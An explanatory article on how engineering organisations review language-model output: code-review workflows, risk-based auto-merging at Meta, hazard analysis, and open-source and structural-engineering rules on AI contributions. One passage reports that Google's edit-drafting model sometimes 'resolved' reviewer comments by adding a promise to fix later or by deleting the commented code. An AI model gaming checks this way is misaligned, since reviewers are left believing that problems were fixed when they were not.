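# Human Review of Language-Model Output in Engineering: When Output Should Be Advisory and How Far Models Replace Human Effort

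## What it means to treat a model's output as a recommendation

A language model is a program that produces text, including code, in response to written instructions. Engineers now use them to draft code, designs, safety analyses and fault diagnoses. Some organisations let a draft take effect only after an engineer has checked it. Others connect the model to tools that act on its output directly, and people review the results later, review only a sample, or don't review them at all.

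Model output is advisory when it changes nothing until a person has judged it and chosen to act on it. A person who clicks "approve" on a change without reading it meets only the second condition. Such approvals cause much of the difficulty in this subject, because company records usually show that someone approved a change but rarely show whether they read it.

### A software change from request to release

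Suppose a customer complains that an online shop rejects postcodes typed with a space. A programmer at the shop passes the complaint to a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The agent finds the function that checks postcodes, changes a few lines, adds a test for a postcode with a space, and runs the test suite.

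The agent has worked on a separate copy, so the shop's shared codebase has not changed yet. Its edits go forward as a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review that colleagues can compare line by line with the old version. Automatic checks run on the proposal, and another language model may comment on it or approve it, which is called automated review. A human reviewer then reads the change and either asks for corrections or approves it. Someone merges the pull request, which means accepting it into the shared codebase, and the company later releases the new version to its customers. If the fix breaks foreign addresses, the team can revert it, which means undoing it with a further change. Researchers often count reverts as a sign of defects, but this is a rough measure because a team may revert sound work for other reasons and may repair a bad change without reverting it.

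Engineers reviewed code this way before coding agents existed. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg et al., 2018) examined about 9 million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016, when people wrote the code. An author previewed a change alongside the results of automatic analysis and sent it to a reviewer. The reviewer commented, the author dealt with the comments, and the reviewer marked the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish. Most changes drew no comment besides the approval.

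A silent approval is an approval with no written comment, and a substantive review is a human review with at least one written comment. The Google figures are a reason not to treat silence as neglect, because a competent reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 24 lines has nothing to write.

### A list of hazards for a braking system

A test can reveal a wrong postcode rule within seconds, but a safety analysis is a document with no such test, so a mistake in it may stay hidden until vehicles are on the road.

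Engineers who design car brakes begin by listing hazards, things the vehicle might do that could hurt someone. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), an analysis for the US road safety agency, identifies nine vehicle-level hazards, including unintended deceleration. It follows ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, under which engineers rate each hazard for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and controllability (whether people could still avoid the harm). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest, or the label QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The analysis derives eight safety goals and 198 requirements from the nine hazards, down to the level of individual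 wheel speed sensors. If engineers miss a hazard, there may be no goal or requirement to address it, and if they rate one too low, everything derived from that rating is less strict.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, gave the name "co-hazard analysis" to a process in which an analyst uses a chat model's answers to help find the causes of hazards. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyze an automatic emergency brake. They compared the unsafe control actions it listed, such as a brake command that comes too late, with those in a published analysis by human experts. When the experts using ChatGPT only named the system and the method and accepted its answer, the list included some new items but missed some of the published ones. When they prompted it step by step, still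 without questioning its answers, the list covered all the published items and added others. The list was fullest when they examined every answer and used it to frame the next question, but this approach also took the most time and skill.

ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than current models, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. Newer models have not removed the need for the expert, though. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on industrial cases of cars delivering unrequested drive force. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly but did badly at assigning integrity levels. The best score was 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that experts had placed at levels A to C were labelled QM, rising to 41.0% when the models were asked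 for step-by-step reasoning. These are the dangerous errors, because a QM label removes the special safety requirements, and many of the wrong answers read well. Wu and colleagues advise experts to concentrate on controllability and on details of the driving situation that the model has left out.

### Four positions for the person

Both examples have a person somewhere in the process, but "a human is in the loop" could describe any of the following arrangements.

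| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Picks among a model's suggestions while doing the work | No suggestion enters the work |
| Reviewer | Reads a finished proposal and must approve it before it takes effect | The proposal waits |
| Supervisor | Sees only the exceptions that software flags, or a sample | Everything outside those cases takes effect |
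| Auditor | Examines the record afterwards | The output has already taken effect and stands |

The last column is the quickest way to tell them apart. Output can be advisory when a person acts as author or reviewer. With a supervisor, it is advisory only in the cases held for their decision. An auditor can find and undo mistakes but not prevent them.

An approval gate puts a reviewer in control, because work cannot pass that point in a workflow until a named person or system approves it. Good review often happens without one. Sadowski and colleagues describe how Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, merged a change only after reviewers had approved it and automatic tests had passed. Microsoft's review tool CodeFlow recorded who had signed off but did not stop an author from submitting without approval. Some open-source projects let trusted contributors commit their changes and have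 them reviewed later. People reviewed code in all three cases, so knowing that a team reviews its code does not establish whether it has an approval gate.

Some gates don't always require a person's approval. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that drafts hazard analyses with a language model and then runs eight automatic checks for faults such as vague wording or unverified standards. If any error remains, the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email until an engineer writes a justification, which it records word for word. The engineer can always read the draft, but a report can go out without anyone's approval if the checks find no errors, so at this gate the engineer supervises only exceptions. The checks mostly cover wording and structure, so an analysis can pass them even if it omits a hazard.

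Authority and competence can also belong to different people. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, a page from a course on building with language models, states that "review checks quality, while approval preserves authority." A department head may have the power to approve a braking analysis without being able to judge it, while a junior engineer who spots the flaw may have no power to stop the release. The value of a human in the loop depends on whether the output is held for their decision, how much of it they see, and whether they could recognise a bad one.

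### What code review is for

Engineers usually say that code review is for finding defects, maintaining common standards, spreading knowledge, and making the team aware of changes. The relative importance of these purposes matters because a model might take over one without serving another.

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the formal inspections used at IBM. Four people took fixed roles: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. After an overview and private preparation, they met, and one of them paraphrased the material aloud, covering every branch of the logic. The meeting was only for finding errors, and the rules barred participants from looking for solutions. Repairs and a follow-up check came afterwards. The whole procedure took 90 to 100 person-hours for systems software. Fagan limited sessions to two hours because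 most teams found fewer errors after that. His concern with early detection came from his first career, in hardware, where, he later recalled, an error cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts.

Inspections of a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna caught 82% of all the errors found by the end of six months' use. One small program can't establish a general rate, but it does show what a team of three to five people could find when they had time and a single task. Even these reviewers had a preparation stage, and Fagan gave its objective as "education".

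Few teams had the resources for this, and over the following decades most moved to reading small changes on their own screens, in their own time. The purposes of review changed too. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors. Twice as many comments suggested improvements such as clearer or shorter code. Some programmers copied in a whole team's mailing list so that everybody would know what was about to change. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company had introduced review mainly to make people write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was a welcome extra.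 All 44 Google engineers who answered their survey thought review was valuable, though only two said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute the shortage of serious defects found in review to reviewers' difficulty understanding the change. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that needs the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Reviewers who knew the files gave deeper comments. When an agent writes a change, there may be nobody who understands it and can answer questions, as a colleague could about their own code. Reviewers do seem to ask less about agent-written code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, a 2026 study of review conversations, comments aimed at understanding made up 17% of human comments on agent-written code, compared with 31% on human-written code. The difference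 could mean that agents write clearer code, or that reviewers think there is nobody worth asking.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now serve all these purposes and that mandatory human review is obsolete.

### Why people supervise poorly what they no longer do

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss its errors, because a machine produced it. A reviewer may approve a wrong integrity level, or may trust a model's hazard list so much that they don't think of a hazard it omits.

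An older, more general worry applies even to a monitor who distrusts the machine completely. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators in process plants and on flight decks who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use. Knowledge of how a process behaves grows only through working with it and seeing the results, so the first generation of monitors relies on skills gained as manual operators, which later generations never gain. Attention also fails after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

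Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot tell which of its decisions to accept. The monitor "has been given an impossible task." The person who takes over when the machine fails also needs more skill than average, since it usually fails when something unusual has happened. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology in three fields had become faster and more reliable but the same ironies remained.

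Not all of this applies to engineers who check a model's drafts. A reviewer can take time to run the code in a pull request or come back to it the next day, while an operator in a failing plant does not have that time. Loss of practice is harder to avoid, since a programmer who has not written a database query for two years is probably worse at judging one. The supervisor of an agent that rarely errs is closest to Bainbridge's operator, because the agent produces long stretches of good output and an occasional failure that looks much like the rest.

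### Effort replaced and effort added

A model augments human effort when it makes a person more productive at a task they still do, and substitutes for it when the task no longer needs human effort. The same change can count as augmentation or substitution, depending on whether one looks at a task, a worker's day or the number of jobs.

In the postcode fix, the agent replaced the programmer's effort in writing the code, but the programmer may not have less work overall. Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review. If agents tripled the number of changes and each took as long to review as before, that would rise to 9.6 hours, more than a full working day. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. Removing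 the easy parts of a job can also make the rest harder, since the person reaches the difficult cases with less practice and less context.

How much of the time saved on writing is lost to extra reading depends on whether unread drafts are useful. The elasticity of substitution, a term from economics, measures how easily one input replaces another. A value well below 1 means that each input is of little use without the other. Drafting and review are such inputs at a company that merges nothing without human approval, so more drafts add little once reviewers have no time left.

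Employment also depends on how much work customers want, so the same effect on each task can lead to fewer jobs, the same number or more. Suppose ten engineers each become able to produce twice as much, counting the time they spend on review. If customers want the same amount of software as before, five engineers could do the work. If lower costs lead customers to want twice as much, the company still needs ten, and if they want three times as much, it needs fifteen.

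## Review workflows described by the companies that run them

Several large companies have published accounts of how they use language models in code review. These accounts are good sources on how a workflow operates but much weaker ones on how well it works. The engineers who built the systems usually write them, and they report the figures their employer agreed to release. Outsiders can't check those figures because the underlying records stay inside the company. Companies that tried the same thing and gave it up also have little reason to write about it.

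### Edits that the author can take or leave

*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model at Google that drafts code edits in response to reviewers' comments, such as a request to check for an empty value before using it. Previously, code authors had to work out and type each fix themselves. They were spending about an hour of active work on each change between sending it for review and submitting it, and the time grew almost in proportion to the number of comments. When a reviewer comments on a line, the system inserts the comment into the code as if a programmer had left a note there, and the model predicts the edit that would answer it. The system discards edits to which the model assigns a probability below a set threshold.

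The first version sent the model's edits straight to the author. Reviewers complained that they did not want a model interpreting their comments, especially since new engineers learn a company's habits through review. In the second version, the reviewer sees the proposed edit while typing the comment and can reject it. If the reviewer does nothing, the author receives the edit with the label "Reviewed". Reviewers are usually pressed for time and move quickly between comments, so an edit can get this label without the reviewer having judged it sound.

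The author sees the edit beside the comment and can apply it with a click, fix the code by hand or dispute the comment. If the author does nothing, the code stays as it was and the comment stays open. Even if the author applies the edit, a colleague still has to approve the whole change.

Out of every 100 comments, the model was confident enough to propose an edit for 49. Reviewers let 33 of those edits through, and authors opened about 11 in full and applied 7.5. With the first version, authors applied 4.9.

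Google accepted more mistakes from its tool for resolving code review comments as the tool developed. It first aimed for 70% of proposed edits to be correct. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reports a target of 50% by May 2023, and Google lowered it to 40% once reviewers could reject bad edits. A lower target makes sense if reviewers filter out the mistakes, but reviewers who took no action on an edit may not have looked at it.

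The 7.5% measures clicks on a button, and an author can apply a wrong edit. The model sometimes answered a comment by adding a note promising to fix the problem later, or by deleting the block of code that the reviewer had commented on. The team filtered out both kinds of edit. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit, closing a comment thread and repairing the problem are different events. It cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. Learning how many of the problems were repaired would take further checks. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) gives a 40% figure for a Google tool that comments on breaches of coding guidelines. That figure is closer to a measure of repair, because the researchers estimated it from later changes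 to the code.

Meta has a similar tool for drafting fixes. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, report that their best model reproduced the engineer's own fix exactly for 68% of a curated set of test comments. In daily use, code authors applied its fix for 19.7% of the comments that called for one. Only code authors see the fixes by default, because a randomised trial found that reviewers took longer when they saw them too. All these figures come from models well behind current ones, so acceptance today may be quite different.

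### A model comments and a person decides

Ericsson, the telecoms equipment maker, uses a language model to comment on code changes that people have written. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues found in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) that simply asking the model to review some code gave poor results, and that it did better when it was also given some of the surrounding code.

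A developer picks a change on a web page or in a code editor. The tool fetches the changed lines, finds the complete Java method that contains them, and sends that method to the model. The instructions vary, but they typically tell the model to be brief, raise only significant concerns, and write no new code. A review comes back in about six seconds, and the developer can act on it, ignore it, or rate it. According to Ramesh and colleagues, the tool only produces comments, so if nobody reads them, the change goes through ordinary review.

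Eight experienced developers judged the model's reviews of ten methods, making 6 positive remarks, 8 neutral and 10 negative. They liked suggestions such as clearer variable names but rejected reviews that gave variables the wrong type, raised irrelevant points or went on too long. Some also noticed that the model had ignored important static fields, which are values shared across a whole class. This is probably because the tool showed the model only the method, and static fields in Java are declared outside methods.

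Nine developers then had access to the tool for fifteen days. Four thought it saved them time. Two used it regularly, five sometimes, and two only once. When a review was unsatisfactory, the most common complaint was that it only explained the code. The tool also found the bugs that the team had planted in 15 snippets, but these were easy ones. Ericsson's tool used small models, Llama 2 and Code Llama, which were already old in 2025. A current model would make fewer factual errors, but it would also miss problems outside the one method it received.

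Irrelevant comments are a problem at other companies too. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) classified 2,000 comments by Meta's existing model reviewer. Only 2.0% concerned security, compared with 19.1% of human comments, and 30.8% concerned best practices and coding standards, compared with 7.2% of human comments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because only the human comments were limited to those that had led to a code change. Maddila and colleagues also note that pull requests at Beko took longer to close, despite the high share of resolved comments.

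DoorDash, the delivery company, tried to limit its AI code reviewer to useful comments. Yarger and Rogal (2026), in *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*, explain that engineers learn to scroll past noisy comments, so the team looked at whether engineers changed their code in response. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, engineers accepted 60.2% of the findings that the reviewer rated high or critical.

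A model can also brief the human reviewer instead of commenting to the author. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a Google Cloud team where every pull request includes a generated guide to what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. The reviewer must still approve the change, but a guide that omits a danger may draw the reviewer's attention away from it. Boonstra also reports that developers facing a constant stream of small approvals start to click "Approve" by reflex. The article gives no figures on how many problems reviewers find with or without the guides.

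### Owners' approval, and agents that review their own work

Some organisations want approval from a person responsible for the code, since other colleagues may not know it well. According to Engineer's Codex's *How Google takes the pain out of code reviews*, a change at Google needs an "LGTM" from a colleague, approval from an owner of that part of the codebase and a sign-off on style, though one person can give more than one of these.

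Such rules assume that the author and the approver are different people, but with a coding agent it is less obvious who the author is. GitHub, the code-hosting company, in effect treats the person who asks its agent, Copilot, for a pull request as an author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person may approve the pull request, but the approval does not count toward the number the repository requires, so another reviewer has to approve it before it can be merged.

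By default, GitHub also requires a person to approve automated workflows, including a project's tests, before they run on Copilot's changes, because the workflows may have access to secret keys. This slows the work, since neither Copilot nor the developer learns whether the tests pass until someone approves the run. Administrators can now waive the requirement, as GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

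Copilot can also review pull requests. It could originally only comment on them, but GitHub began allowing it to approve them in September 2026 (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This setting is off by default. Administrators who turn it on can limit it to certain file paths, for example letting Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to the payment system. Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds to the change afterward, as a person's would. Where only one approval is required, Copilot's can be enough, without any human review.

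A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The September announcement does not address whether Copilot's approval counts on a change that Copilot wrote. If it does, Copilot could write, review and approve a change that a person requested, and that person's approval, the only human one available, would not count. The announcement also gives no data on how often Copilot approves changes that later fail.

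Owners can also approve a change before seeing its test results. Boonstra's team uses a "Conditional LGTM", in which the reviewer reads the code and approves it on condition that it passes its tests. The reviewer does not need to do anything more once the tests pass, which saves a 12-hour wait when colleagues work in distant time zones.

People outside these companies also want a named owner. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, who were more willing to spend time on a model-written change if an identifiable person would maintain it after it was merged.

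### Routing by risk at Meta

Meta gives each change a risk score and uses it to decide which changes people must read. A rule that every change needs human approval, by contrast, applies equally to a spelling correction and a rewritten login system.

The score began as an alternative to code freezes. Meta held back changes at times such as Black Friday, when its services were busy and few engineers were around to fix problems. Experts drew up lists of sensitive files, but these also blocked harmless changes, such as a new comment in a sensitive file. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, a statistical model trained on past changes, some of which had caused severe faults. It uses facts such as how many files a change touches and how well its author knows them. The researchers also trained language models to judge risk from the code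 itself, and checked both methods against past changes.

| Changes held back | Share of severe faults caught by the statistical model | Share caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The last column is calculated from the ratios reported by Abreu and colleagues. Both methods do far better than chance, but holding back only the riskiest tenth of changes still lets through more than half of the severe faults.

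When the score blocks a change, the change's author sees the score, the reasons for it and some ways to lower it. The change stays blocked by default, but the author can revise it, wait for the freeze to end or ask a manager to make an exception.

Meta has since used the low end of the scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that finds changes safe enough to merge without a human reviewer. Within a year, changes per developer had risen by 51%, mostly because of coding agents, and the number of significant lines in each change had roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

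Suppose an agent at Meta deletes some unused code by following a "runbook", a stored set of instructions for one type of job. RADAR first checks that the runbook's changes over the previous 60 days caused no production incidents and that few were rejected by human reviewers or later reverted. Fixed rules then exclude certain code, including anything open-source or covered by US financial reporting law. The risk score must place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the runbook is on a list of those with strong records. Finally, a language model reads the change. It can approve the change only if every part fits a safe category, such as added tests, and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or more.

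A change that fails any stage goes to a human reviewer. A change that passes every stage waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it, and then merges automatically. The agent's output is no longer advisory, because a change can take effect without anyone looking at it.

RADAR has stricter rules for changes submitted by people, who may have used a model to write them. By default, only the safest 5% qualify, and their authors can merge them at once or wait for a reviewer. A colleague reviews some of these changes after they merge, and nobody reviews those that pass a further, stricter test.

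Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Their median time in review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which cannot be an ordinary percentage because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero.

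The safety figures are weaker evidence for automated review than they look, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to fail anyway. The table indicates that the half of past changes the language model scored as riskier contained about 89% of the severe faults, and the safer half about 11%. A change in the safer half was therefore about one-eighth as likely to cause a severe fault, when human review was standard for both halves. RADAR's other rules narrow the selection further. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random, so their comparison cannot show how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented.

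It is also hard to tell what Meta gained by loosening the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterward, but the paper does not give the earlier rate. One part of Meta has relaxed the threshold for automated changes so far that the score hardly matters, and relies on the language model's reading instead.

Skipping human review also means that people don't learn from reading the change. Adams and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for now because the changes RADAR covers differ from those people typically review, but they expect the balance may shift as RADAR covers more.

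An unnamed large company has also replaced its code freezes with risk scoring, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026). *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) proposes a risk score for Amazon Prime Video, where managers have blocked all changes around live events. Its best model caught 83% of risky changes on average. Code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines added or deleted.

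Risk routing would be hard to copy in most other branches of engineering. Meta has a huge number of past changes with known outcomes to learn from, can release a change to a few users first, and can undo it quickly. A team that designs brakes has far fewer past designs to learn from and can't undo a change to a part while someone is driving the car.

### Several agents in stages

A Place for Mom, a US company that helps families find care for older relatives, built its Grace platform with coding agents from the start and has run it since November 2025. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, the team produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 (81%). Each pull request went through a "10-stage multi-agent review pipeline". The team produced roughly 80 pull requests a week, but AAIF does not give the team's size.

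The article promotes a conference talk and does not describe the ten stages. It doesn't explain what a person sees after the agents finish, what that person can change, or whether a pull request waits if they do nothing. The merge rate doesn't make up for these omissions, because the 656 unmerged pull requests may include ones the agents rejected, ones the team abandoned and ones still waiting, and the 2,822 merged ones may include bad ones. AAIF gives a little more detail about Datadog, a software monitoring company that handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Datadog's agentic reviewer looks only for reliability risks and must verify a concern before raising it.

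Maddila and colleagues describe ARCTIC, a staged review system at Meta. After an agent writes a change, one model reads the developer's conversation with the agent and works out what the developer wanted. A second model summarises what the code does without seeing that conversation, and a third scores the mismatch between the developer's intent and the summary from 0 to 100. A separate reviewer proposes passages that deserve attention, and a second pass removes its weaker findings.

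The developer who asked for the change sees the inferred aims, the mismatch and the flagged passages, and can open the full code. If the mismatch is low and the reviewer has flagged nothing, the developer can merge the change without waiting for a colleague, but only after declaring it correct. Under ARCTIC, that developer's approval can be enough, whereas GitHub does not count approval from the person who requested the change.

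Meta introduced this route in spring 2026 and attributed no defects to the changes that took it. However, developers reverted 0.33% of those changes, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The difference may come from a small number of reverts, since only 78 authors were completing the process in a week, but it is a reason not to rely on the count of zero defects.

The flagging stage is also weak. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. It raised no concern about roughly 42% of them, and in just under 10%, at least one of its top five findings pointed to the right place. It did much better than Meta's previous model reviewer, but a developer who sees no flagged passages still knows little about whether the change is sound.

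The developer is then the only person who might understand the change, and may not have read it closely. Austin Brown, principal engineer at A Place for Mom, calls this problem "comprehension debt". An engineer there can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand it well enough to fix it when it breaks at night.

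## Written rules on who must check and who is accountable

Under ARCTIC, a developer at Meta has to declare a change correct before merging it. The developer may have studied every line or only seen that the tests passed. Written rules can specify what a person must do before taking responsibility for a model's work, and several open-source projects and engineering institutions have published such rules. They are good evidence of what an organisation requires, but not of what people do. A Linux developer who counted how many contributors followed one such rule found far fewer than there should have been.

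### LLVM's rule that authors read first

LLVM is an open-source toolkit for building compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor. Anyone can propose a change, and the project's maintainers review it. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project managed without a formal rule against nuisance contributions until 2025, when language models made them much more common.

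LLVM lets contributors use any tool they like, but they must read and review everything a model writes before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for the work. They should be able to answer questions about it during review and be confident that it is worth a maintainer's time. The same rule covers design proposals, bug reports and comments on other people's changes. LLVM also asks contributors to label work that contains a lot of generated material, and strongly recommends that they write the description of each change themselves.

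The reason LLVM gives is that maintainers have little time. Under its "golden rule", the project should gain more from a patch than its maintainers give up by reviewing it. If a maintainer needs two hours to check a generated patch that she could have written herself in one, the project loses by accepting it, even if the patch is correct. LLVM calls such a patch "extractive" because the sender gets free design and review work from the maintainers. Before language models, maintainers would often review whatever arrived, since a person who had put effort into writing a patch might become a long-term contributor. A generated patch takes much less effort, so it is a weaker sign of interest. Other projects have the same problem. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) links a growth in contributions to open-source projects to code becoming easier to generate.

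LLVM advises contributors to make a change smaller, simpler or more useful. It also accepts some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone reading the change. For example, it treats a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning, as a strong sign that a change is correct and worth having.

LLVM forbids agents from acting in its online spaces without human approval, and gives the @claude agent on GitHub as an example. It also forbids review tools that post comments no person has checked. LLVM would probably accept a tool like Ericsson's, which a developer chooses to run and whose comments only that developer sees. It has made one exception so far, for a bot that maintains some of its build files.

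If an LLVM maintainer thinks a change breaks the rule, they can post a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve the change, moderators can lock the conversation. But maintainers can't see whether contributors have read their own patches. Their main test is to ask questions, which has become easier to pass without understanding the patch because a contributor can paste in a model's answers. LLVM discourages this, but a maintainer may not be able to tell when it happens.

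Some project members wanted a stricter rule. DevClass quotes one who thought an overly permissive policy "betrays the duty of care we have to our users."

### Zig's ban and the Linux kernel's disclosure tag

The Zig programming language project has banned all model-written contributions. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits generated code and prose, paraphrases of generated text, and the use of a model to correct spelling or translate.

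Zig's AI ban applies even when the code is good. *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026), which gives the Zig Software Foundation's position, compares reviewing a newcomer's work to poker, where people say you play the person and not the cards, because the project is betting on the contributor more than on the first patch. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *Zig’s Anti-AI Contribution Policy*, points out that even if a model helps someone submit a perfect change, the time spent reviewing it does nothing to bring the project a new contributor it can trust. LLVM has the same concern on a smaller scale and forbids the use of AI tools on issues it has set aside for beginners.

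Bans can also rest on doubts about the tools. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, unanimously approved a ban in April 2024. *AI policy approved* (Górny, 2024) gives the wording. The council may reconsider if someone makes the case for a tool that poses no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

Two other projects have reconsidered total bans. QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, had a policy of declining any contribution its maintainers believed a model had helped to write. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* reports that in May 2026 a developer proposed accepting disclosed AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical edits and small bug fixes. Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, dropped its total ban in November 2026. It now tries to reduce generated contributions but allows exceptions when necessary, according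 to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

For part of 2026, Linux kernel contributors were supposed to disclose a model's help with any patch by adding an "Assisted-by" tag. They also had to understand what they submitted. At first the tag named the model and its version. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the longer form gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information.

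The tag was meant to help maintainers decide how to review a patch, but too few people used it for that to work. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports a count by kernel developer Sasha Levin, who found the tag on about 10% of 18,533 changes in a nearly finished version of Linux. Developers believe that AI tools are used much more often than that. Many contributors had not heard of the requirement, and others left the tag out on purpose. In a mailing-list reply, Stoakes (2026) quotes Vlastimil Babka as saying that nobody could enforce the requirement, since a person can deny having used a model.

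Linux kernel maintainers agreed to drop the tag for declaring AI-generated code at a meeting in Prague on October 8, 2026, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). By early November, the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer had a section on the tag. A person must still review all the generated code, take full responsibility for it and sign it off. An agent may not sign, because only a human can legally certify the right to contribute the code. An agent that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state what it could not test, but it must never send the result itself.

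The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to explain which tools they used, on which parts, and with what prompts. Maintainers can then treat the patch like any other, ask for more tests, put it at the back of the queue or reject it. After the Prague meeting, maintainers wanted this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent record of each change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether a model wrote the code. This will make defects harder to study, although a tag would have been a poor guide anyway, because most users of AI may have left it out.

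### Structural engineers and independent checks

Structural engineers had detailed rules on checking long before language models, because a mistake in a calculation can bring down a bridge. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* applies those rules to language models. It advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior who is too confident to ask for help. It also advises them to ask for one step at a time, such as the formula for the bending strength of a beam, and to look up the equation in the design standard, since models sometimes invent equations and clauses. Whoever used the model is responsible for the work.

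A second engineer should then check the work as if a graduate had produced it. The Institution strongly discourages firms from using a model for this check because it believes models lack the experience and judgement to recognise subtle but serious errors. Designers can use a model to look for gaps in their own reasoning, but once they issue the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility.

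Checks on British road and bridge projects fall into categories 0 to 3. The more demanding designs, in categories 2 and 3, need a check by a separate team or organisation. For these, the Institution wants the software to be independent as well as the people. The designers must record which model they used, and the checkers must not use that model or any tool built on it. Many companies' in-house tools are commercial models under another name, so two firms could believe they were using different tools and still miss the same errors. Having Copilot review a change written by Copilot's coding agent would not meet this requirement.

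Some of the Institution's advice is out of date. The Institution tells engineers to have the model describe a calculation and leave the arithmetic to a person, citing an answer that GPT-4 gave in June 2025. Current models can run code to do arithmetic, so the risk of a wrong sum is much smaller. The argument for independent checks is less dated, since a stronger model can still repeat its own mistake when asked to check its work.

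### Responsible charge

When a licensed engineer in the United States seals a drawing, the client and the builder rely on it without redoing the calculations. The seal is useful to them only if a qualified person made the decisions behind the drawing. If engineers could seal any finished design after looking it over, an unlicensed designer could do the work and pay for a seal. A late check is also bad at catching omissions, such as a missing safety valve, because the drawing shows only what the designer included.

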